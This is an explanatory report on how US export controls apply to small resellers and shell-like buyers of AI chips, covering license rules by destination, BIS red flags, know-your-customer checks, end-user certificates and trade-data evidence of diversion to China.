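# Screening Small and Shell-Like Exporters for Diversion of AI Chips

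## Small exporters, AI chip sales and the rules they must meet

AI chips, or AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built to train and run AI models. The United States restricts where these chips may go, chiefly to limit what reaches China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Diversion means sending controlled goods to a place, user or use other than the one declared or permitted. The research group Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached a total equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

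Much of the work of preventing diversion falls to the companies that sell the chips. For example, a seller may have to decide whether to fill an order from a small company it has never heard of. The company wants two servers, each holding eight AI chips, for a customer in Kuala Lumpur. The order is worth several hundred thousand dollars. The company has a registration number, a website and the money to pay, and its customer may well be real.

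Neither the destination nor the size of an order is enough to show whether chips are being diverted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips in the mid-2020s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Much of that demand came from data centers renting computing time to Chinese companies, which looked lawful at the time, although some of the chips probably went on to China as well. Institutions in China also buy in small lots. The research organisation C4ADS found a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two Nvidia A800 data-center chips and ten gaming cards. The university has supplied a design institute that belongs to a state-owned defense manufacturer.

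### From chip designer to end user

The sales chain usually starts with a designer such as Nvidia or AMD, which has a contract manufacturer make the chip, most often in Taiwan. A server maker such as Super Micro or Dell then builds four to eight chips into a server. Very large customers buy from the server maker directly. Smaller ones tend to go through a distributor (a wholesaler) and then a reseller, often a local firm that installs and supports the servers. The end user is whoever holds and uses the chips at the end of the chain.

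The small firms involved are mostly resellers, located on either side of the border. A reseller in California may buy servers from a distributor in California and ship them to Malaysia itself. Another, in Kuala Lumpur, may order from a regional distributor and deliver within the city. "Small exporter" here means either kind of firm, since both can divert servers. Sometimes one reseller sells to another, which puts the server maker three or four sales away from the end user.

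Each seller in this chain normally checks only the company it sells to, for both commercial and legal reasons. A reseller's customer list may be its most valuable asset, and a distributor that learned the end user's name could offer to supply that user directly, so even an honest reseller has reason to say little. The EAR include guidance on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller looks at who a buyer is, who owns it and whether its order makes sense. Under that guidance, a seller does not have to verify what its customer says unless a specific rule requires it or there is a red flag, a circumstance that obliges the seller to ask further questions.

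C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a stricter duty, stating that BIS regulations require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain. This fairly describes what an exporter must declare, because a license application must name the end user, but it seems to overstate what every seller must verify for itself when the papers look clean and no red flags have come up.

### Four buyers behind the same order

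Suppose four different companies send in the Kuala Lumpur order, word for word the same.

One is an honest small business with six employees. It builds computing clusters for hospitals, one of which is waiting for two servers. The company is two years old and has thin accounts, and its website is poor because its work comes by word of mouth.

Another is a careless reseller with an office and a steady trade in ordinary business computers. A new customer offered it a good margin on two AI servers and signed a statement that the customer would use them itself. The reseller asked no further questions. It believes the information it put on the order is true, but the customer intends to send the servers to China.

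The order might also come from a shell company, a registered company with little or no real business, staff or premises. The company might be four months old and share its address with hundreds of other firms. It might name a real hospital as the end user, even though the hospital has never heard of the company.

Front companies buy on behalf of a hidden customer, and those that also run a genuine business are the hardest to recognise. In *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*, the journalist Nover relayed a report that a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai sold more than 1,000 Dell servers with Nvidia H100s to Russian companies between April and August 2024. If the report is right, a supplier that looked the company up would have found a pharmaceutical business. The company may have been acting for the Russian buyers from the start, or it may have seen a profit in reselling, and its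 registration papers would look the same in either case.

All four companies can produce a certificate of registration and a bank reference. They can also sign an end-user certificate, which states who will use the goods, where and for what, but this is only the buyer's word until somebody checks it. The honest business may well look worst on paper, because a young company with few records looks like a shell company, while the front company may look best because it has traded for years. A seller who asks only whether the buyer is a real company will therefore turn away some honest customers and approve the most capable dishonest ones. The careless reseller poses a different problem, because it answers every question about itself truthfully but can't disclose what it never found out.

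### Who the exporter is, and what a seller must know

US law distinguishes three movements of goods, and any of them can need a license. An export is a shipment out of the United States, such as sending the two servers from California to Kuala Lumpur. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as sending the servers on to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, such as selling the servers to another firm in Kuala Lumpur.

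The EAR apply to the goods throughout this process. The foreign direct product rule extends them to certain items made abroad with US technology, including many chips that never enter the United States. A foreign-made AI chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after a foreign company builds it into a board or a server (National Law Review, 2026). The rules therefore still apply to a Malaysian reseller that buys a Taiwanese server containing such a chip from a Singaporean distributor.

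The legal exporter is often the supplier's customer, so the heaviest legal duty can fall on the smallest and least experienced company in the chain. When a server maker in California sells and delivers machines to a reseller in California, it has made a domestic sale. If the reseller then sends them abroad, the reseller is the exporter and must determine whether the shipment needs a license and apply for one if it does. Even in a direct sale to a foreign buyer, the buyer can agree in writing to take over the licensing duty. Its agent in the United States, commonly a freight forwarder, then becomes the exporter.

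Suppliers further up the chain can also be liable. The EAR forbid anyone to sell, ship, finance or service controlled goods with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true or an event will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate avoidance of facts. A salesperson who reads an email about installing the servers in Shenzhen but books the order as Malaysian has knowledge in this sense, even if nobody confirmed the plan.

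BIS's guidance tells companies not to "self-blind", which means deliberately avoiding information about a sale. For example, a company may not instruct its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use, end user or destination country. A policy of not finding out gives no protection, and BIS will usually count it as an aggravating factor. The seller has to check only its immediate customer and may rely on that customer's word, but this is not a complete excuse if the seller has deliberately avoided other information.

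Liability can also arise well after the sale. Suppose the server maker sold in good faith and learns a year later that the machines are running in Shenzhen without a license. It may not then repair them or send spare parts unless BIS authorises it, because it would be servicing goods with knowledge of a violation. A seller that was deceived and had no red flags before it faces much less risk over the original sale, but still some, because BIS can generally impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving knowledge, and goods that pass through Malaysia on the way to China count as an export to China.

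Two settlements announced in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) show how large penalties can be. Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, had no license when it sent machines worth about $126 million to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a company in China that was on BIS's Entity List, a list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows. The German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million over sensors and software, produced outside the United States, that it had supplied to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, said Bosch had had several opportunities to avoid the violations by being more vigilant. Neither case involved AI chips or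 a small company, but the same rules apply to a six-person reseller, and a penalty of twice the value of an AI server order could easily put one out of business.

In a criminal case, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted willfully, which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. A convicted individual faces up to 20 years in prison. A reseller that ignored an obvious warning sign may owe a civil penalty without having committed a crime. Court records therefore probably contain more people accused of inventing end users than people who never asked who the end user was, regardless of which is more common.

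### Which destinations need a license

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which binds at once while the agency still takes comments. It requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the agency considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Reexports to the five countries and transfers within them also need a license, so a Malaysian reseller that sells a server to a Malaysian customer now has to consider US licensing even though nothing crosses a border.

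No license is needed in the five countries if the ultimate consignee (the last party to receive the goods) or the end user is headquartered in the United States or has a parent company that is. The exporter must then file a monthly report. According to the National Law Review, the report identifies the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, the quantity and its total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. Because the exception depends on the recipient's nationality, a small American exporter needs a license to send two servers to a Malaysian hospital, even though an American cloud company can keep filling its own data center in Malaysia without one.

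The five countries join an older list. Since November 2023, BIS has required licenses for advanced AI chips going to most countries in its country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the countries covered, from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe, including Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan. The list does not include India or any of the five newly added countries.

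The United Arab Emirates was on that list. In July 2026 BIS moved it into a favored group, A:5. The general requirement doesn't apply to members of that group, so the November rule covers the UAE by name. Most shipments of advanced AI chips there still need a license, which BIS will presume it should grant. A shipment doesn't need one if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on a list of parties that BIS has approved in advance.

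Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 45 countries, up from about 40. The following summary of who needs a license and how BIS treats an application draws on that paper and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

| Destination of the AI chips | License needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Yes | Presumption of denial, but case by case for some lower-performance chips for China and Macau |
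| Remaining countries on the older list, such as Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved the consignee and all end users in advance | Presumption of approval |
| Other countries, such as India | Not because of the destination, but possibly because of who is buying or what the data center does | Depends on the buyer and use |

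In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the treatment of some chips for China by moving Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, the Chinese purchaser must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers. An H200 in China may therefore be lawful, but not if it arrived there through an undeclared sale in Malaysia.

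The last row of the table matters most for front companies. Since 2023, a seller has needed a license for advanced AI chips meant for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company itself operates. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes as closing an ambiguity. In November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS stated that the control had always covered sales on behalf of such companies, including sales in which one of them was the purchaser "directly or indirectly". On that reading, a sale to a Malaysian front company buying for a hidden Chinese customer needed a license all along.

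Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and the National Law Review describes them as retroactive. These objections mainly concern data centers that rented computing time to Chinese companies without moving the chips. They give little help to a front company that sent the servers themselves to China, because that shipment needed a license under any reading of the rules.

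The November rule now also covers such rentals. A seller anywhere in the world needs a license if it knows the chips are destined for a data center that gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule also adds duties to keep records about the data center's customers. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, and the 16 chips in the Kuala Lumpur order would make up about 2% of it. The threshold applies to the total computing power the data center supplies to those companies, not to the size of the shipment, so even two servers can need a license if they are going to a data center already above it.

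The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Diffusion Rule would have put advanced AI chips under a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, but BIS never enforced it. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would drop the rule, citing the burden on industry and the offence to countries placed in the second tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS took eighteen months to replace the rule and issued guidance in the meantime, including the eleven red flags that WorldECR (2025) reported.

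Dates matter in reading the criminal cases, because many concern shipments from before November 2026, when exporting to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand did not in itself require a license. A seller sending servers to Kuala Lumpur in 2024 needed no BIS license if the declared buyer was really Malaysian, so naming a false Malaysian end user made it look as though no license was required. BIS should now review the same order before it ships, though goods already in transit on 19 November can arrive under the old terms until 19 December 2026. A domestic sale to a reseller in California still needs no license, and neither does an ordinary shipment to a company in India. In both cases, the seller may be the only one who checks the buyer before the servers ship.

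## Checking a new small buyer before the sale

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) is the main guide to what a seller should check. It gives eleven red flags specific to AI chips and seven due-diligence actions for new customers, and it adds to the general know-your-customer guidance in the EAR.

A&O Shearman described the actions as recommended, and a seller does not break a rule simply by skipping one. The red flags matter more legally, because a seller that notices one and ships anyway may have the knowledge that makes it liable.

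A hypothetical order shows how the checks work. A nine-month-old trading company in Pune, India, asks a California distributor for two servers, each with eight H100s. The servers are for a chain of diagnostic clinics that plans to train software to read scans, and they will be housed in a commercial data center outside the city. Because they are going to India, BIS won't see the order unless the distributor finds a reason to apply for a license.

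BIS doesn't prescribe an order for these checks. It makes sense to start with the easiest ones, because the seller can rule out a buyer that fails one without making a site visit.

| Step | Evidence it yields | Who supplies the evidence | Independent of the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the company | Business license, registration number | Buyer and company register | Partly, since the register records what the founders filed |
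| Date its incorporation | Registration date | Company register | Yes |
| Trace its owners | Shareholdings, location of the ultimate parent | Buyer, register and commercial databases | Partly, since a shareholder may hold shares for somebody else |
| Test its address and web presence | Maps, photographs, website | Public sources and buyer | Partly, since the buyer writes its own website |
| Compare its business with the order | Trading history, planned use | Mostly the buyer | Rarely |
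| Screen it against government lists | A match or no match | US government | Yes |
| Obtain an end-user certificate | Signed statement of user, place and purpose | Buyer, sometimes the end user too | No |
| Confirm that the site can run the servers | Letter about power, cooling and space | Data center operator | Yes, if the seller contacts the operator directly |
| Resolve red flags | Explanations and supporting records | Whomever the seller asks | Depends on whom it asks |

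### Identity, age and owners

BIS suggests asking a customer for its full name, address, contact details, line of business, website and role in the transaction, and asking a new customer for a copy of its business license. The seller can compare the answers with the company register in the buyer's country. This exposes a company that doesn't exist or has dissolved. If the contact details don't match, it may also expose someone using a real company's name. It doesn't catch a shell company, which is registered like any other, and the Pune company would also pass.

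The register also gives the date of incorporation. BIS tells sellers to evaluate it and gives incorporation after October 2022 as an example of what to look for. The United States first restricted these chips that month, and someone trying to evade the controls may well set up a new company. The test was fairly narrow in early 2023, but by December 2026 it picks out every company less than about four years old, including the one in Pune, and very few of those have anything to do with smuggling.

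Two of the red flags concern purchase history. One applies to a customer that never received advanced AI chips before October 2022, and the other to a customer that did but whose imports have increased significantly since. Together they cover nearly every customer except those that were already buying before the controls and have not bought much more since, and there can't be many of those after four years of rapid growth in AI. The flags are also hard for a seller to apply, because its records show only its own sales to the customer. To learn about the customer's other purchases, it has to ask the customer or buy trade data.

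Ownership matters more, because the sale needs a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS treats it as a red flag if the seller can't determine where the ultimate parent is headquartered, or if the customer refuses to say or gives incomplete information.

A nine-month-old company has usually not had to file annual accounts yet, so the company register holds little beyond what the founders declared when they formed it. In the Pune file, two residents of India each hold half the shares. The distributor can confirm that they are the registered shareholders, but the register doesn't show where they got their money or whether one of them holds the shares for somebody else.

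### Address, website and line of business

Several of BIS's red flags apply mainly to small firms. A residential address is one if the customer orders too many chips for personal use and names no other place where it will use them. Sixteen H100s going to a flat would raise this flag, but a single card for a student's computer would not. Other red flags are little or no online presence and suspicious differences between the English version of a company's website and the version in another language. A salesperson who reads only English would need a translation tool to spot these differences.

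BIS also treats it as a red flag if the reported end user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. A reseller may reasonably work from a rented desk, because it doesn't intend to run the servers there, but a supposed end user with no premises has nowhere to put them. For the same reason, it is a red flag if the consignee is a bank, a mail center, a freight forwarder or a shop that doesn't deal in electronics and would have no use for a large quantity of AI chips. An unknown delivery or installation address is a red flag for a company of any size. So is a purchaser's address in one of the countries on the older license list, although in that case the seller needs a license anyway.

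The Pune company rents a desk in a large serviced office that dozens of small firms use as their registered address. Its five-page website went up eight months ago. Neither is unusual for a young trading company, but a cautious seller would count such a thin website as a red flag. The clinics are easier to check because they have premises that appear on maps, patients who leave reviews and a website several years old. None of this evidence comes from the trading company.

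The seller then has to judge whether the order fits the business, which is another of BIS's seven actions. A clinic chain might want sixteen H100s to train a model on its own scans, especially if it wants to keep patient records under its control. But renting the computing power for a few months might be cheaper. The distributor can ask what software the clinics will run, how much data they have and who will maintain the machines. Vague answers are a bad sign, but good answers are weaker evidence because a dishonest buyer with some technical knowledge can prepare them.

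### Why list screening misses new companies

The US government publishes a Consolidated Screening List of parties subject to trade restrictions. It includes BIS's Entity List, the Treasury Department's list of sanctioned persons and the State Department's list of parties barred from the arms trade. Software can compare a customer's name with the full list in seconds, so this check is the easiest part of the procedure to carry out and document.

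List screening works only on parties that the government already knows about. An agency has to notice a company, gather evidence against it and publish its name before a search can return a match, and a company formed last month has done nothing yet for an agency to notice. When BIS lists a front company, the people behind it can register another under a new name, at a trivial cost compared with the price of two AI servers. A clean result for the Pune company therefore means very little, because any company of its age would probably get one.

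Addresses are more useful than names here because people who set up a new company sometimes keep the old office. BIS treats a customer address that matches or resembles a listed party's as a red flag. According to Kharon, a company that sells screening data, BIS began adding addresses to the Entity List in their own right in 2024. But cheap office buildings also house many honest firms. Suppose an electronics trader on the Entity List once gave the buyer's Pune building as its address. The distributor now has a red flag, but the two companies might be connected or might just both have wanted cheap office space.

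### Companies that listed parties own

A search by name also misses subsidiaries of listed companies unless BIS has listed them separately. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule (90 FR 47201), which extends the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which those parties own 50% or more.

The rule is not in force in December 2026. It took effect on 29 September 2025, but BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November under a trade truce in which China suspended its export controls on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*). The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again, which is hard to predict because the rule has become leverage in the trade talks.

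If the rule returns, sellers will have to add up the stakes of all listed owners, including owners on different lists. In an example from Kharon, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the rule covers Company C. The calculation starts afresh at each level, so if Company C owns half of Company D, the rule covers Company D too, even though the listed companies' combined economic interest in it is only 25%. If the listed companies together held only 49% of Company C, neither C nor D would be covered through that chain, even if C owned all of D.

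The Affiliates Rule is based on ownership, so it doesn't cover a company that a listed party controls through board seats but owns less than half of. It also doesn't cover companies in the United States, even a California reseller wholly owned by a listed Chinese company. Such a reseller would still need a license for any export that requires one.

The rule would probably add less for AI chips than for other goods, because a Chinese ultimate parent already triggers a license requirement. It would matter mainly when the listed owners are headquartered outside China, or when several of them hold stakes and none is clearly the parent.

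Lawyers disagree about whether one part of the rule, Red Flag 29, still applies during the suspension. Under Red Flag 29, a seller that knows a listed party owns some of a foreign company must find out how much. If it can't, it needs a license or a license exception before it proceeds. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that this duty continues during the suspension. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, writing about the original suspension, said that BIS had suspended all the changes the rule made to the EAR, which would include the new red flag. Lowenstein Sandler's reading seems more likely to be right, because the parts of the EAR that the extension amended include Part 732, which contains the red flags.

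The disagreement barely changes what a careful seller should do. Kharon quotes BIS guidance that a company acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed party would likely violate the controls, whatever the ownership percentages, so a seller that discovers a listed shareholder has good reason to ask questions now. No listed party appears among the shareholders in the Pune file, so the Affiliates Rule would not help the distributor even if it were in force.

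### What an end-user certificate is worth

BIS recommends getting an end-user certificate before doing business with a customer at home or abroad. The certificate should identify all the parties to the transaction and say what the customer will do with the goods, such as use them itself, keep them in stock, resell them to a named company or rent out their computing power. BIS also suggests that it cover:

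- the addresses where the goods will be delivered and installed
- the headquarters of the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents
- the items and their export classification numbers
- a promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same requirements on to later buyers
- the signer's name, title, phone number and email address, with a date and signature

The customer should also certify that it won't send the chips to prohibited military-intelligence users or for use in weapons of mass destruction.

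A signed certificate is not independent evidence, because a person prepared to smuggle servers is unlikely to hesitate to sign a false statement about them. The certificate is useful mostly because it gives the seller details to check elsewhere. A phone number may belong to the wrong country, or the stated line of business may be unrelated to computing. BIS asks sellers to look for errors of this kind and adds that unwillingness to attest to something may itself be a red flag. If the goods later turn up in China, a signed certificate also helps establish who made false statements and to whom.

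The form has a gap for resellers. A customer that is not the end user should give the name and address of the "known" end user, but a reseller that buys for stock can truthfully say it doesn't know of one yet. The seller then has a complete certificate but no one beyond the reseller to check. In the Pune file, the trading company names the clinics and the clinics' IT manager has also signed, which is better than many sellers would get.

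BIS also wants sellers to tell customers, before doing business, that the goods are subject to the EAR and need a license for certain countries. This makes it harder for a buyer to claim later that it didn't know the rules applied, which would help prosecutors show willfulness. The seller learns nothing about the buyer by giving this notice.

### Power, cooling and the data center's other customers

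BIS recommends that suppliers get a written statement from the data center where the servers will be installed, confirming that the end user has permission to operate there and that the site can run the type of server ordered. If the data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space, that is a red flag. BIS considers it good practice for suppliers to visit the site or have an independent certified auditor confirm the statement.

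An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so two need about 20 kilowatts and enough cooling to remove that heat. Most homes and small offices would struggle to provide either. A shell company can get a website and a mailing address for very little money, but it can't run AI servers at a mailing address. It could still name a real data center that has the power and cooling, so the distributor should find the operator's address itself and write there, rather than accept a letter that the buyer forwards.

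Under BIS's 10-megawatt test, data centers with at least that much capacity for AI servers deserve additional scrutiny because they could give Chinese companies access to enough chips to train AI models. A site of that size could hold several hundred eight-chip servers, so the test doesn't help a seller assess a buyer that wants two, though those two may end up in a building that meets it. Another BIS red flag covers companies that rent out computing power and can't confirm that their users have no headquarters in China. It applies to the clinics only if they plan to rent out their spare capacity.

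Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a seller must now also consider how much computing power the data center supplies to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. To show that it did not know of use above the rule's threshold, a seller must obtain information about the data center's own customer checks and be able to produce it for BIS. According to National Law Review, the information must cover whether persons in those countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. This is broader than the Affiliates Rule, which covers only ownership. The seller must keep records of the information it obtains and, in a sale without a license, tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's authorization.

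Under this rule, a data center that can't or won't provide enough information raises a red flag. BIS will presume that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the flag first. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that suppliers can't treat missing customer information as evidence that no license is required. The law firm expects some data centers will have to amend their contracts to get the information from their own customers.

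This could be awkward for small orders. The Pune data center rents space to dozens of tenants, most of whom own their servers, and the operator may not know who uses them. It also has little reason to give its customer-screening records to a distributor that is delivering two machines. Microsoft or Google could probably insist on seeing the records, but a small seller can't. On a strict reading of the rule, the distributor might have to turn down an honest clinic because the data center where it rents a single rack has incomplete records.

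### Resolving red flags and deciding

By this stage the distributor has three red flags to resolve. The trading company bought no AI chips before October 2022, has a website with little information, and shares a building with a company on the Entity List. BIS gives no formula for deciding whether an explanation is adequate. A reasonable approach is to look for evidence from sources the buyer doesn't control.

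The company didn't exist in 2022, which explains the first flag, its missing purchase history, but doesn't show that it is honest. The distributor checks whether the two companies sharing the building have directors, phone numbers or shareholders in common, and finds none. The website matters less if the clinics confirm the order. The distributor can find the clinics' main number itself, call it, and ask for someone other than the manager who signed the certificate. It can also ask why an established clinic chain is buying through a nine-month-old company. A plausible answer might be that one of the company's directors used to run the clinics' computer systems, which the clinics could also confirm.

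The distributor then has four choices:

- It can ship if the explanations hold up and no license requirement applies.
- It can hold the order while it waits for an answer, for example from the data center.
- It can refuse the order.
- It can apply for a license, which it must do if it learns that the real customer has a Chinese parent and it still wants to make the sale.

Under the EAR's know-your-customer guidance, a seller that still has reason for concern after asking its questions should drop the transaction or submit the facts to BIS in a license application. For an order of two servers, many sellers would probably rather lose the sale than wait for a decision, and the buyer can then take the order to a seller that asks fewer questions.

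Suppose the Pune file exists in two versions. In the first, the clinics want the servers and will use them. In the second, a director of the trading company has already agreed to sell the servers to a buyer in Shenzhen, and the clinics' IT manager has agreed to sign the certificate. The business license, shareholdings, website and serviced office are the same in both. In both, the clinics and the data center are real, and the data center truthfully confirms that it has the power and that the clinics have rented a rack. The certificates also match word for word. The certificate is the only false document in the second version, and it is false because of what the signers intend to do.

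A call to the clinics might distinguish the two versions, but only if the caller reaches someone outside the scheme who would know about a purchase of this size, such as the finance director. An inspector who visited the data center before delivery would see the same empty rack in both versions. No physical difference appears until after the sale, when the diverted servers either never reach the data center or are removed from it.

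These checks catch less careful schemes. A call to the supposed end user will expose a forged signature, and looking up the address on a map should show that a buyer's claimed data center is a residential flat. The checks are therefore worth doing, but failing them is much stronger evidence of a problem than passing them is of honesty.

### What sellers do in practice

Grunewald interviewed former employees of server makers for an essay in The Substrate. They described central compliance teams that vet customers, and said one company made customers renew their end-user certificates every six months. Renewal may catch an honest customer whose plans have changed, but a dishonest one can sign the same statement again. The former employees also described little checking of customers' customers. If checks usually stop at the immediate customer, the Pune distributor's call to the clinics would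 be more than many sellers do.

One executive at a server manufacturer said that properly verifying all end users is "practically impossible", according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Nvidia expected to sell more than 6 million AI chips in the year of the article, which lends the claim some support. But a seller need not check all customers equally closely. If, for illustration, 1% of those chips were sold in two-server orders, that would be 60,000 chips, or 3,750 orders of sixteen. If each order took two working days to check, the whole industry would need about 35 full-time staff. The true share is unknown and could be several times higher, but labor alone doesn't seem to make the task impossible.

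Getting information is probably the harder problem. The Economist describes responsibility for compliance as diffuse and reports that servers often change hands after passing the initial checks. A compliance team can check its own customer thoroughly and still have no right to see that customer's sales records.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would create the post of chief compliance officer and a separate team to assess the national security risks of its products, services and customers. The officer will oversee all of the company's compliance, including export controls, and report to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board. Nvidia had originally planned for the officer to report to a board committee, according to Bonifacic (2026), *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*.

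Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers* quotes John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, who called the new post "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". Busenbark doubted whether the officer could change how the chief executive is overseen. For small buyers, it matters more whether Nvidia makes its distributors and server makers report whom they sell to, because the Pune company would never deal with Nvidia directly.

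A supplier that can't tell good buyers from bad ones can also stop selling to a whole region, but this blocks honest orders along with dishonest ones. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* on the technology site Lowyat.NET. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help prevent unauthorised reexports. His government could compare those names with its own tax and customs records, which a distributor in California can't see.

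## Small orders, split orders and resale

Checking a buyer costs a seller about the same whether the order is for two servers or two hundred, but a small order leaves much less profit to pay for the check. An eight-chip H100 server costs roughly $200,000 from the maker, based on the prices Epoch AI gives for known cases. A distributor that kept 5% of each sale would earn $20,000 on two servers. Sending an employee abroad to look at the site might cost $5,000, a quarter of that profit. On two hundred servers, the same trip would cost 0.25% of the profit.

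In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over Super Micro servers that allegedly went to China. The prosecutors said company staff must normally inspect the site of any customer buying more than eight high-end servers, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Under that rule, an order for eight servers, or 64 chips, needs no visit. Checking whether the customer's data center has enough power doesn't help either, because almost any commercial data center can power a few servers.

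Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that companies have an incentive to do only the minimum needed to avoid legal trouble. They add that BIS is reportedly reluctant to use its power to impose civil penalties without evidence of knowledge.

Small orders also tend to pass through more intermediaries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names three major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) and describes a much more diffuse network of small resellers around the world. It describes following every chip's full paper trail through that network as infeasible. Nvidia has said that it sells mainly to well-known partners who help it comply with the rules, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Even if that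 is true of Nvidia's own sales, it is weak evidence about the third or fourth sale of the same server.

A seller that turns a buyer away usually doesn't share the reason. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected that distributors who noticed red flags would generally not alert BIS. The buyer can then try another distributor, which starts its checks without knowing what the first one found.

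Freight forwarders, which arrange transport and customs paperwork for exporters, are better placed to notice a pattern, because one forwarder may carry goods from several sellers to the same warehouse. But a forwarder works from the shipper's description of the goods and may know nothing about who will use them. Small shipments also don't stand out physically. Grunewald and Aird put the weight of an eight-chip H100 server at about 123 kg, so two of them make an ordinary air cargo shipment. They also thought customs officials in the likely transit countries weren't trained to tell controlled chips from uncontrolled ones. Some intermediaries may knowingly take part in the diversion. The people indicted in Taiwan include the head of a customs-clearance company, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

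### What trade and procurement records show

The best public evidence on small shipments comes from a September report by C4ADS (2026). C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. This average is somewhat more than the maker's price of one H100 server, and about two-thirds of the $400,000 that a server cost in one reported smuggling deal. The 50 could include a few big shipments and many tiny ones, but their combined value would buy only about 67 servers at the maker's price.

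An earlier investigation by All Eyes on Wagner, *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), found even smaller shipments, counting six worth $642,060 in total. A Vietnamese company with apparent links to a Chinese one sent shipments of 8 and 16 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to a company in Hong Kong. Adding these six to the 50 could count some shipments twice, because both investigations used trade data for overlapping years.

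C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents named. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese chip sellers have told reporters they relabel shipments as tea or toys, and a search for Nvidia chips in trade data would miss those. The 50 shipments therefore probably came from exporters who saw no need to hide what they were sending. These shipments may be larger or smaller than other exporters' shipments, and their declared values may be wrong.

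C4ADS also looked at purchases inside China. In contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, it found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 per chip. Buyers often bundled the chips with many other products in large contracts, and the sellers were often little-known regional resellers without an established license to sell Nvidia products. In one contract described in the group's fact sheet, a state-owned institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

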